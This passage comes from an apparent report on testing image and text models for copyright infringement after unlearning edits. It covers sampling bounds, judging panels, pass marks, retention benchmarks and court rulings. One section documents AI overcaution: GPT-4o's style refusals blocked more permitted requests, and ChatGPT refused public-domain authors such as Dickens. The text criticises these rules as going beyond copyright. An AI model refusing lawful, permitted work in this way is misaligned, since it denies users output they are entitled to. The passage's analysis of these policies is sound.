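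The subscribers' prompts can provide a better denominator. In August 2026, the court issued two orders on sampling, one for private prompts and outputs and one for public ones. Twigger discusses both in *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*. According to ACEDS's *Disney v Midjourney When the Gen AI Output Is the Evidence*, the orders set out how one side can trust a sample its opponent drew. Such a sample could show how often real users receive infringing pictures, while the lawyers' prompts show what a determined person can obtain. Midjourney later asked a district judge to overturn parts of Richlin's ruling, though the hearing covered in Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* concerned the studios' own development of AI.

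An evaluator may also want to search for failures by adjusting each prompt based on the last result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against counting the steps of such a search as separate trials, because 100 prompts that each build on the one before make up a single trial. The evaluator should report any infringing picture the search finds, but leave the search's attempts out of the rate.

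### What a clean result proves

In the illustrator example, the evaluator generates 50 images from each of the 40 prompts, or 2,000 in total. The panel finds none too similar to any of her 30 works. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If each image has a probability p of infringing, and the images are independent, the probability of finding none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

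(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 2,000 images, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so the clean result is compatible with up to 1,500 infringing images per million. A model that infringed once in every 1,000 images would still have about a 14% chance of producing no infringing images in this test.

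*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the exact form of this bound to put an upper limit on the chance that an unlearned language model's next answer leaks forgotten information. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so if a prompt in the illustrator's test produces no failures in 50 images, the upper bound on that prompt's failure rate is nearly 6%.

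Many tests of language models take the most probable word at each step instead of sampling. This always gives the same answer and can hide less probable ones. In an example from *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), edited models seemed to have forgotten a new bus route number when tested this way, but the number reappeared when the researchers drew 64 random answers from each model.

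#### Images from the same prompt

The 0.15% bound assumes that the 2,000 images are independent, which is unlikely. Images from one prompt share its words, so many of a prompt's 50 images may copy a memorized illustration if the prompt triggers it, and all 50 may be harmless if it doesn't. Checking the fiftieth image from a prompt therefore adds much less information than trying a new prompt.

Kaur describes a standard correction, called the design effect:

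effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results are correlated among images from the same prompt. A value of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means either all of a prompt's images infringe or none do. The table shows the correction for different ways of generating 2,000 images.

| Prompts × images per prompt | ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
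|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 40 × 50 | 0.1 | 339 | 0.9% |
| 40 × 50 | 1 | 40 | 7% |
| 200 × 10 | 0.1 | 1,053 | 0.3% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound about six times as high. Using 200 prompts with 10 images each recovers most of the lost precision without generating more images. The new prompts have to differ in more than wording, since paraphrases of one request may also give the same result.

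These bounds are approximations, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for related questions in tests of language models. If all 2,000 images are harmless, they contain no information about how infringing ones cluster, so the evaluator has to assume a cautious value of ρ or estimate it from the unedited model.

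#### Running the unedited model

The evaluator should give the same prompts to the unedited model. If that model produces 40 infringing images and the edited one produces none, the edit probably helped. If neither produces any, the test provides no evidence that the edit did anything. The second result could easily occur with a little-known illustrator, as Gandikota and colleagues' test of modern artists suggests.

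Kaur argues that nobody can judge how much a clean result means without a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the problem. Finding no failures on 40 test prompts also puts no limit on the failure rate for users' actual requests, unless the evaluator has a reason to think the prompts resemble those requests. Using subscribers' prompts, like those the parties will sample in *Disney v. Midjourney*, would provide such a reason.

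### Screening large samples

Detecting rare failures takes far more images than people can judge. Suppose the evaluator generates 100,000 images, of which 100 infringe. Screening software flags 90% of the infringing images (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
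| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged images infringe, even though the software is right about 99% of the time. Harmless images are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the infringing ones. A flag therefore can't serve as a verdict, but screening with the software reduces the number of images the panel has to judge from 100,000 to 1,089.

The ten missed images are harder to deal with because a random check of 1,000 unflagged images would probably find none of them (the expected number is 0.1). Even then, there could still be about 300 infringing images among the 98,911. A better check is to plant known copies among the images and count how many the software flags. If it flags 90% of them, the evaluator can divide the upper bound by 0.9, which raises it from 0.15% to about 0.17%. The planted copies should include partial and altered ones, or the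 measured sensitivity will be too high.

Real detectors may be much less specific. Hoag and colleagues chose the best of 14 vision-language models for their test, and it was right only 67.7% of the time on 14,809 labelled images. That accuracy and its F1 score of 71.3% imply that it flagged nearly half of the images labelled as not containing the intended subject. Some of those images may have shown another character or logo, which the detector was also meant to report. But a screen that flagged harmless images at that rate would send nearly 50,000 of them to the panel.

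### A panel that follows the legal stages

The panel needs two groups because courts decide what copyright protects separately from whether someone took too much. The first group, made up of copyright lawyers and an experienced illustrator, prepares the target sheets. At least two members should filter each work independently, then record where they disagreed and how they settled it. The group also decides which works have such thin protection that only a near-identical copy would infringe.

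The second group consists of people without special training, perhaps seven for each pair of pictures. They see an output beside the illustration it most resembles, with the protected elements marked. They first say which of those elements appear in the output, then whether the output takes too much of the protected expression. As long as the Ninth Circuit keeps its intrinsic test, a separate group could judge the total concept and feel of the pictures without being told which elements are protected.

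Lay judgements of similarity vary, and irrelevant information can shift them. The judges should therefore not know which model made an image, what the prompt was or whether anyone suspects copying. The evaluator should show them outputs from the edited and unedited models mixed together in random order.

The judges also need some pairs with known answers, including lawful resemblances. *InGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for image models, includes a category of lookalikes in its test set. One prompt describes "a round blue robot animal without ears", which shares features with the Japanese cartoon character Doraemon. The researchers treat lookalikes as different characters under their own policy, so the lawyers should check the resulting images before using them as examples of lawful similarity.

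#### Reporting disagreement

Percentage agreement can be misleading when infringement is rare. If only one image in 1,000 infringes, two judges who always answer "no" agree every time without detecting anything. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a sample of 200 images, He and colleagues found that GPT-4V matched the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was 0.65. The human judges' kappas with one another were usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

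The six judges were the researchers, and they only had to recognise famous characters. Laypeople would probably agree less often when deciding whether a copy takes too much protected expression from an unfamiliar illustration.

Kappa summarises the disagreement but does not show whether it affects the result, so the evaluator should also report how the votes were divided. Suppose all seven judges find infringement in 5 pairs, at least four find it in 12, and at least two find it in 40. The evaluator could use the majority count of 12 as the main result and give 5 and 40 as the range. If the edit passes even with 40 failures, the disagreement does not change the result. If it passes with 5 but fails with 40, the result depends on the voting rule, and the evaluator should say so.

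Seven judgements on each of 1,089 pairs make 7,623 judgements. At two minutes each, they would take about 254 hours, which is a good reason to use the full panel only for major versions of the model.

### Zero, a rate or parity

A copyright owner would naturally ask for a pass mark of zero infringing images, which fits the law's focus on individual outputs. But this standard favours developers who test carelessly, because one who generates 100 images is much more likely to find no infringing ones than one who generates 100,000. Developers also can't guarantee that a model will never produce an infringing image. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression is necessarily imperfect.

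A maximum failure rate makes the tolerated risk explicit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If the developer expects a million relevant requests a year and the parties will tolerate at most ten infringing images, the limit is one in 100,000. The evaluator should compare this limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, because a test may find no failures by luck. For the upper bound to meet the limit, the test would need about 300,000 independent images without a failure, so the 2,000-image test is far too small.

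The limit also has to account for users who keep trying. If 0.15% of images infringe, someone who generates 100 independent images has about a 14% chance of getting at least one that infringes.

Kaur proposes a way to decide how strong the evidence should be. The evaluator compares two possibilities, such as an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of half that. Suppose that approving a bad model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely before the test. The evidence then has to favour the acceptable rate by 100 to 1, which takes 9,204 independent images without a failure. The 2,000-image test would favour it by less than 3 to 1. Whoever sets the pass mark has to state how harmful each mistake would be, because the formula needs those values as inputs.

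Parity requires the edited model to infringe no more often than a reference model retrained without the illustrator's work. This allows for similarities that arise without access to that work. Reisizadeh and colleagues show how common such matches can be in a test about fictional authors. A language model retrained without the answers still gave a correct one 17% of the time in a single attempt, and at least one 62% of the time when given 128 attempts, so it would have failed a test with a pass mark of zero.

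Guessing a fictional author's field of study is much easier than reproducing an illustration by chance, so the allowance for an image model should be far smaller. Parity has other drawbacks for copyright:

- Retraining is usually too expensive.
- The reference model may have learned the same protected expression from fan art or unlicensed copies. The edited model could then match it and still infringe regularly.
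- Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. By Kaur's calculation, reliably detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.
- A small test may find no significant difference simply because it is too small. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as parity.

For most copyright complaints, a maximum rate for each comparison work is the best of the three options. The developer should investigate and fix any near-copy the panel confirms, even if the rate is below the limit. A retrained model, if one exists, can help show whether remaining similarities come from the illustrator's work or from common ways of drawing the same subject.

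#### Who should choose

The developer should not choose the pass mark alone, since it benefits from a lenient one. The illustrator is harmed by missed copies but not by an edit that also blocks lawful pictures, so she has a reason to demand zero missed copies. Engineers can calculate how many images must be tested for a given limit, but they have no special authority to decide how much infringement is tolerable.

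If the test is part of a settlement, the two sides should negotiate the limit, the prompts, the sample size and the voting rule, and ask the court to approve them. The August orders in *Disney v. Midjourney* are a partial precedent, because the studios and Midjourney agreed in writing on how to produce the public prompts and outputs. If the two sides in a settlement can't agree on a limit, a judge could set one after hearing from both.

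A developer that tests its model voluntarily has no opponent to negotiate a pass mark with, so it could ask an independent evaluator to set one after consulting artists and users. The developer could then publish the pass mark before generating any images. A court would not have to accept it, and an output could still infringe copyright even if the model had passed.

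## Checking that lawful output survives

A model that can barely draw will meet any limit on infringing images, so the test needs a second pass mark for lawful output. Copyright law leaves everyone free to use the ideas, techniques and stock elements in the illustrator's work, and to use her protected expression as well once the copyright expires.

The law does not require anyone to supply this lawful output. A developer may sell an image model that can't draw treehouses, and copyright gives users no claim. Failing the second pass mark therefore shows that the edit was imprecise, but it doesn't show that the developer broke the law.

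### Choosing what should survive

The unprotected column of the target sheet lists most of what the model should still be able to draw. Suppose the illustrator paints woodland scenes for children in ink and watercolour, and her best-known character is a fox in a patched green coat. The evaluator could write prompts for:

- her genre, such as "animals at a bedtime party in the forest";
- her technique, such as "loose watercolour over ink lines";
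- her subjects, such as "a treehouse at night";
- similar but distinct characters, such as a fox in a sailor's jacket;
- works out of copyright, such as John Tenniel's drawings for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which the model may copy as closely as it can;
- comment that needs none of her expression, such as a cartoon mocking sentimental picture books.

Entries in the disputed column should stay out of this score, since nobody can say with confidence whether losing them is a fault.

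The edited and unedited models get the same prompts. A lawful request can still produce an unlawful picture. For example, "a treehouse at night" might return the illustrator's own rope bridge, crooked chimney and red door. The panel should discard such pictures before calculating what the edit lost. The judges then decide whether each remaining picture shows what the prompt asked for, at a usable quality. Drawing a different treehouse is not a loss, so they should not ask whether the edited model drew the same picture as before.

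### UnlearnCanvas

Early research on style erasure rarely measured what else the model lost. *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the papers behind ten erasure methods. Seven tested style erasure, but none quantified the damage to other content.

Their benchmark starts with 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and trees. Fotor, a commercial service, converted each photograph into 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures. Each picture has labels for its style and object, so researchers can check whether a model that has unlearned a style can still draw a dog.

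The researchers continued the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. It named the style of the model's outputs correctly 98% of the time. A comparable classifier trained on WikiArt paintings managed only 56.7% on generated images, so the artificial styles made the measurements much more reliable. After erasing a style, the researchers calculated three percentages:

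- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images requested in the erased style that the classifier does not assign to that style.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images requested in the other styles that it assigns to the right one.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of requested objects that it recognises.

The table gives the averages for nine methods. ESD is the steering method described earlier, and CA is the method that replaces a concept with a more general anchor.

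| Method | Erased style gone (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Objects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| SHS | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
| FMN | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 |

After UCE erased a style, the model failed to draw a recognisable object more than half the time, although UCE looks as good as ESD on the first column alone. Every method that removed the style in over 90% of images kept 81% or less of the other styles. CA, SPM and SEOT kept over 92% of the other styles, but the style they were meant to erase was still recognisable in about 40% of images.

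The choice of method depends on the pass marks for erasure and retention. If a developer needed 95% erasure and 80% retention on both measures, only ESD would pass, while only SalUn would pass if the marks were 85% for erasure and 90% for retention.

#### Narrower targets

In the same study, Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried to erase single combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping cats in Van Gogh's style and dogs in Picasso's. This experiment is closer to what copyright requires, because an owner can usually object to a particular treatment of a subject but not to the subject or style alone.

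ESD removed the combination 91% of the time. Afterwards, the model succeeded with only 5% of requests for other objects in the same style and 15% of requests for the same object in other styles. After SalUn, the model succeeded with 62% and 71% of these requests, but SalUn removed the combination only 42% of the time. The researchers suggest that ESD did so much damage because it learns from a single prompt, which gives it little information about where the erasure should stop.

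They also erased six styles one after another, as a developer might when complaints arrive separately. UCE's average retention fell from 81% to 29% after the second request. With several methods, later edits partly restored styles that earlier edits had removed.

These figures can't substitute for a copyright test. The styles are effects applied to photographs, so the benchmark has no composition invented by an artist to protect and no work to compare outputs with. The styles are also unusually easy to tell apart. The styles of illustrators in the same genre overlap much more, so an edit to remove one illustrator's style could harm the others more than the table indicates.

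### Damage to other styles in newer methods

Methods from 2026 have reduced the trade-off between erasure and retention but not eliminated it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports that ESD erases styles strongly but noticeably lowers image quality. Two later methods, RECE and SPEED, preserve quality but sometimes fail to erase the style. The paper's own method did well at both erasing styles and preserving quality.

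*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures harm to other artists' styles with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A lower score means the sets are more alike. After Van Gogh was erased, the paper's method, CARE, scored 4.80 for Caravaggio, compared with 6.84 for an earlier method, AdaVD. For Picasso, CARE scored 5.86 and AdaVD 6.82. CARE did slightly worse on Andy Warhol, at 8.59 against 8.36.

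The same paper tested negative prompting, the technique that worked well in He and colleagues' experiment on blocking characters. It suppressed Picasso's style more than CARE did, but the FID for several other styles rose above 90, so an evaluator who tries it should check what else it suppresses. FID can penalise harmless changes, so it works better as a warning of damage than as a count of lost lawful pictures.

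Damage can also build up over repeated edits. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), researchers erased 100 styles in sequence. SPEED, which had preserved quality well after a single edit in the other study, failed badly. RECE and another method, CUIG-GradProj, produced what the researchers call aesthetically collapsed images. Their own method, CEASE, kept the remaining styles best among the edited models. A developer who received one complaint a week would reach 100 edits in about two years, so the retention test has to be repeated after every few edits and has to include the prompts for earlier complainants.

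Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAPE, found that the damage from erasing a style is less concentrated among its near neighbours than the damage from erasing an object. The closest styles are not always the most damaged, so the illustrator's retention set should include some distant styles, such as woodcuts and oil portraits, as well as other watercolours.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5 to check whether an edited model can still imitate artists it was not asked to forget. The test includes modern artists such as Kelly McKernan and Tyler Edlin, which makes it more relevant to current complaints than a test on Rembrandt. When the model is asked to forget McKernan, the test counts a successful imitation of Edlin as a good result. This is consistent with copyright law, although Edlin might object to being imitated.

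### A pass and a fail for the same edit

In the illustrator's test, the panel found no infringement in 2,000 images from the edited model. The evaluator then writes 200 retention prompts in five groups and uses each model to generate five images per prompt. The results below are invented and count only lawful images that match the prompt.

| Group (200 images per model) | Unedited model | Edited model | Retained |
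|---|---|---|---|
| Her subjects | 190 | 171 | 90% |
| Her genre and technique | 184 | 46 | 25% |
| Similar but distinct characters | 176 | 132 | 75% |
| Works out of copyright | 180 | 117 | 65% |
| Unrelated requests | 196 | 194 | 99% |
| Total | 926 | 660 | 71% |

If the pass mark is 90% in every group, the edit fails. It suppressed the illustrator's pictures partly by making the model bad at ink and watercolour, including Tenniel-like drawings that nobody owns. This damage also explains some of the edit's success in the first half of the test, since a model that rarely produces a competent watercolour is less likely to copy one of hers.

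A single overall figure could hide the failure. With 4,000 unrelated images per model instead of 200, and the same success rates, total retention would be 93%. Academic benchmarks often include a large set of everyday scenes, which helps detect general damage but provides little information about outputs in the illustrator's genre.

The retention figures also need error margins, but here the lower bound has to reach the pass mark. An observed 90% from 40 prompts would not show that true retention is at least 90%, so the evaluator should either test more prompts or set a pass mark that allows for the uncertainty.

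### Parody and fair use

Some lawful pictures use the illustrator's protected expression, and these are much harder to test. Suppose a user asks for the fox in the patched green coat evicting rabbits from their burrow, to mock her books as smug. The parody works only if readers recognise the fox. A court would be much less likely to excuse the same picture if a stationery company printed it on birthday cards.

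Both users could receive the same file, so a panel that looks only at the picture can't tell whether the model should have produced it. The *Sedlik* jury had to consider context when it excused four posts that reproduced the Miles Davis photograph. The U.S. Supreme Court also focused on one use when it ruled for Lynn Goldsmith in 2023, the licensing of one of Warhol's Prince portraits to a magazine. It expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series.

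An evaluator can add a purpose to the prompt, for example by asking a chatbot for the fox once for a parody of the illustrator's books and once for a birthday card. This would show whether the system responds differently to the two stated purposes. But anyone who wants a birthday card can claim to be writing a parody, so a system that accepted every such claim would suppress very little.

The evaluator also cannot solve the problem by adding parodies to the retention set, because a recognisable fox counts as a failure in the first half of the test. The same image would lower one score and raise the other. It makes more sense to leave these images out of the retention score and report how many plausible parodies the edit blocks. The parties should see that number before they agree on a limit for infringing images, because a limit close to zero will also eliminate most parodies that show the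 character.

### Rules that go further than copyright

Some developers deliberately block output that copyright probably allows. Willison (2023) quoted an example from the hidden instructions for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. If a user named a recent artist, ChatGPT replaced the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and the artist's main medium. These replacements resemble entries in the unprotected column of a target sheet, so the user still got the genre and technique.

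OpenAI chose a firmer rule for the image generator it released in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the company took a "conservative approach" and added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* quotes the company as saying it still allowed "broader studio styles". Requests for the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, sometimes worked and sometimes produced a copyright warning. The distinction is awkward because much of a studio's style can come from one living director.

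The addendum gives no success rate for the artist rule, but its results for the whole safety system show that refusing more requests can also block permitted ones. On difficult prompts from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of acceptable results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that were not refused from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the latter share barely changed, from 99.6% to 99.3%. Wrongful refusals evidently concentrate near the boundary of a rule, so a test of ordinary requests would miss most of them.

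#### Policies in 2026

OpenAI's more recent documents leave the status of the image rule unclear. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions artists' styles. The September card reports separate results for sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but not for imitating artists.

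The company may still refuse requests that name a living artist, but other requests can lead to imitation. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reports that ChatGPT signed imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with real cartoonists' names, including Brendan Loper's. A rule triggered by artists' names could miss this if the user asked only for a *New Yorker* cartoon.

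For text, OpenAI widened its restrictions in July 2026. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots that the research outlet No Latency published on July 15. ChatGPT and Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats, and Google's Gemini complied without any. ChatGPT would still imitate dead authors.

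By July 27, ChatGPT was refusing those requests too. The Next Web infers that OpenAI had stopped limiting the refusals to living authors and now applied them to authors still in copyright. That doesn't fit one of the site's own examples, Charles Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels anyone may copy in full. The refusals may also have little effect on what ChatGPT writes. In Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026), it declined to write a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, then offered a story with the characteristics she is known for.

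#### Livelihoods and private control

The main argument for such rules is the harm to artists' markets that the Copyright Office described. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), experts preferred the human writers' passages when the models had only simple instructions. After the researchers trained the models on an author's books, even experts often preferred the AI's version for both style and quality.

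This is good evidence that a model can produce an attractive substitute, though a preference for a short passage doesn't prove a lost sale. It also shows that having a chatbot refuse requests that name an author has limits, since the most convincing imitations came from models trained further on the author's own books.

Developers also have a legal reason to be cautious. Style can contribute to infringement, as it did in *Steinberg*, and asking for a particular artist's style makes a close copy more likely. Refusing the request takes much less work than examining each output, and the developer avoids defending a borderline picture in court.

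A company that blocks a style gives the artist control that copyright law does not provide. Unlike copyright, the company's rule need not expire or allow parody. The block prevents an art student from lawfully using the model to study a living painter's brushwork, and it might also prevent the painter from getting help with her own drafts. The public has no say in the rule either, and OpenAI changed its treatment of dead authors within two weeks without announcing it.

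This objection becomes more serious as more companies adopt the same rule. As long as Gemini imitates authors freely, ChatGPT's refusal is mostly an inconvenience. If every major service refused, artists would have something close to a property right in style that no legislature had created. One company's caution is defensible, but an industry-wide ban that also covers public-domain authors such as Dickens is much harder to justify.

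### Testing a living-artist rule

A test for substantial similarity can't show whether a rule against imitating living artists works, because the rule is meant to stop such pictures even if they don't resemble any particular work. The evaluator first has to find out what the developer wants to achieve.

If the aim is only to refuse requests that name a living artist, the evaluator can count refusals. The test should also count wrongful refusals, using prompts that name dead artists, ask factual questions about living ones or mention someone who shares an artist's name. These counts don't measure what users can get by other means. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the system refused to imitate the photographer Alex Webb but helped the user get around the rule by suggesting adjectives and photography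 terms to describe the look and providing a sample prompt.

If the aim is to stop recognisable imitation, the evaluator needs a style classifier or human raters, and prompts with and without the artist's name. The pass mark should allow for resemblances between human artists. In the study by Gandikota and colleagues, the unedited model's imitations scored barely higher for similarity to the artist's work than real works by similar artists. If the goal was to bring imitations down to that level, the model needed almost no correction, and erasure with ESD reduced similarity far more than necessary.

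If the aim is to protect artists' incomes, outputs alone can't show success. Someone would have to find out whether the illustrator received more commissions after the rule took effect, and whether the rule caused the increase.

The same output can count as a success under copyright and a failure under a living-artist rule, or the reverse:

| Output | Test based on copyright | Rule against imitating living artists |
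|---|---|---|
| A new scene in the illustrator's manner, with no protected elements from any one picture | Keep, or report as disputed | Block |
| A near-copy of a picture by an artist who died in 2010 | Block | Outside the rule |
| A new scene in Van Gogh's style | Keep | Keep |
| A living artist's character, requested by the character's name | Block if it takes enough protected expression | Outside the rule if it covers only requests for a style |

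The last row describes a current complaint. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* reports that Axel Scheffler is "seriously considering" a lawsuit over AI pictures that place the Gruffalo, the children's book monster he draws, in settings such as Oktoberfest. A user can ask for such a picture without mentioning Scheffler or his style.

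## What a test of outputs cannot settle

Suppose the edited model passes both halves of the illustrator's test. The panel finds no infringing images in a very large sample, and the model generates woodland scenes as well as it did before. The illustrator may still have a claim. The developer could have infringed her copyright by training on her pictures, the model itself could count as a copy of them, and laws other than copyright could protect her name or the look of her work. The test can also be unfair to the developer, because a similar picture is lawful if the model produced it independently of her work.

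### Independent creation

To show that an output is independent, a developer has to rule out every route by which the claimant's work could have reached the model. That includes routes through someone else's copy, because copying from a copy still counts. Pointing out that a model has no intentions isn't enough, because copying can infringe even when it is unconscious. In 1976 a New York court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" with "My Sweet Lord", although he hadn't realized he was copying the tune.

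CommonCanvas, a family of image models, shows how hard this is. Its developers tried to avoid unlicensed pictures altogether by training on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated terms. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that the collection was less than 3% of the size of the LAION web collection, but that people judged the largest model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

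CommonCanvas can still draw a recognisable Mickey when a user types "Mickey Mouse". Bogen and colleagues attribute this to personal photographs in the training data, such as pictures people took at Disney World. The photographers had licensed their own work, but they couldn't license Disney's rights in the character. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports similar results for SpongeBob SquarePants from a version called CommonCanvas-XL-C.

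The connection between Mickey's name and his appearance could also have come from the captions. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, 2024) reports that many of the photographs had no captions, so the developers used an existing generative model to write them. That model could have passed on the connection if it had learned to recognise Mickey from unlicensed pictures.

Disney would still have to show that a particular output copied protected expression. The US copyright in the first Mickey Mouse cartoons, from 1928, expired in 2024, so an evaluator would have to look for features that Disney added later. Both papers also use individual pictures to illustrate the problem, and these show that it can happen but not how often. A little-known illustrator is less exposed to the problem because far fewer people photograph her characters.

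### The limits of retraining

A developer accused of copying the fox in the patched green coat might train a second model without the illustrator's pictures. If the second model also draws the fox, the developer could argue that her pictures did not cause the first model's output. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The remaining data might include fan art or a photograph of a child holding one of her books, and both models could have learned the fox from those images.

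The illustrator could make the opposite argument if the second model never draws the fox. Bogen and colleagues find this argument more convincing but still flawed, because training involves chance and the fox might have disappeared anyway. Training several models with her pictures and several without them would help separate her influence from chance, but would multiply the compute needed for retraining.

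Alkhatib and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating a retrained model as the standard for unlearning. In one of their tests, an image classifier retrained without a chosen set of pictures still labelled 33% of them correctly, because it could generalise from the remaining pictures. The original classifier labelled 84% of them correctly.

Weights close to those of a retrained model don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Alkhatib and colleagues changed the weights of five image classifiers by no more than 2% of their overall size. Accuracy fell by 12% in the least affected classifier and 82% in the most affected. They deliberately disturbed the first layer, so these results don't predict the effect of an unlearning edit. However, the results show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects.

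A developer might instead try to prove independence with a log of the training run, listing the examples used at each step and the resulting change in the weights. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem that such logs can be forged under idealised assumptions, including unlimited freedom to choose examples. The developer can then find different data that produces exactly the same changes, and list that data in the log in place of the disputed picture. A court can also demand the original files and question engineers under oath, so the problem is more serious for an outside evaluator who has only the log.

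Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the comparison with two limits on outputs. The model must respond acceptably to at least a share 1 − α of the requests it should serve, and fail to do so for at least a share β of the requests it should not. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.99, those shares are 90% and 99%. The limits resemble the illustrator's two pass marks, and an outsider can check them without a retrained model. The researchers accept that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy data-protection laws, which restrict how companies use personal data. Such guarantees may also not satisfy copyright law if the model contains a copy or the developer made unlawful copies during training.

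### Whether the model contains a copy

American copyright law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A DVD qualifies even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model can qualify too. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The model is then a copy of what it has memorized, whether or not anyone prompts it to produce the work.

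AI companies tend to blame the user's prompt when a model reproduces published text. When *The New York Times* showed that ChatGPT could continue the newspaper's articles for hundreds of words, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that a toothpick also contains the *Times*'s lead article, if you measure the right part and convert the length into English.

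The comparison is weak because the instructions for reading the article off a toothpick would have to contain as much information as the article itself. A prompt with one paragraph of an article does not contain the next five, so that information has to come from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore locate the copying in training and treat a recited article as evidence of it. They leave open whether the copy in the model infringes, since fair use might excuse it.

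Models memorize some works much more than others. In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered long passages of some famous books from language models, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* notes that they extracted books such as *Harry Potter* nearly unchanged, and suggests that how easily a work can be extracted depends on how often it appears in the training data and how targeted the prompt is. Such results are good evidence that a model contains a particular book, but not that it contains every book in its training data.

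#### Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs in reproducible form (Particle.news, *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose information about its training. OpenAI had appealed by August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

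The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Cripps' *AI training on trial* explains that Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a download could count as importation, but rejected the claim because the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", as quoted in DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells, she reasoned that using copies to make a model does not make the model an infringing copy if it has never contained the works.

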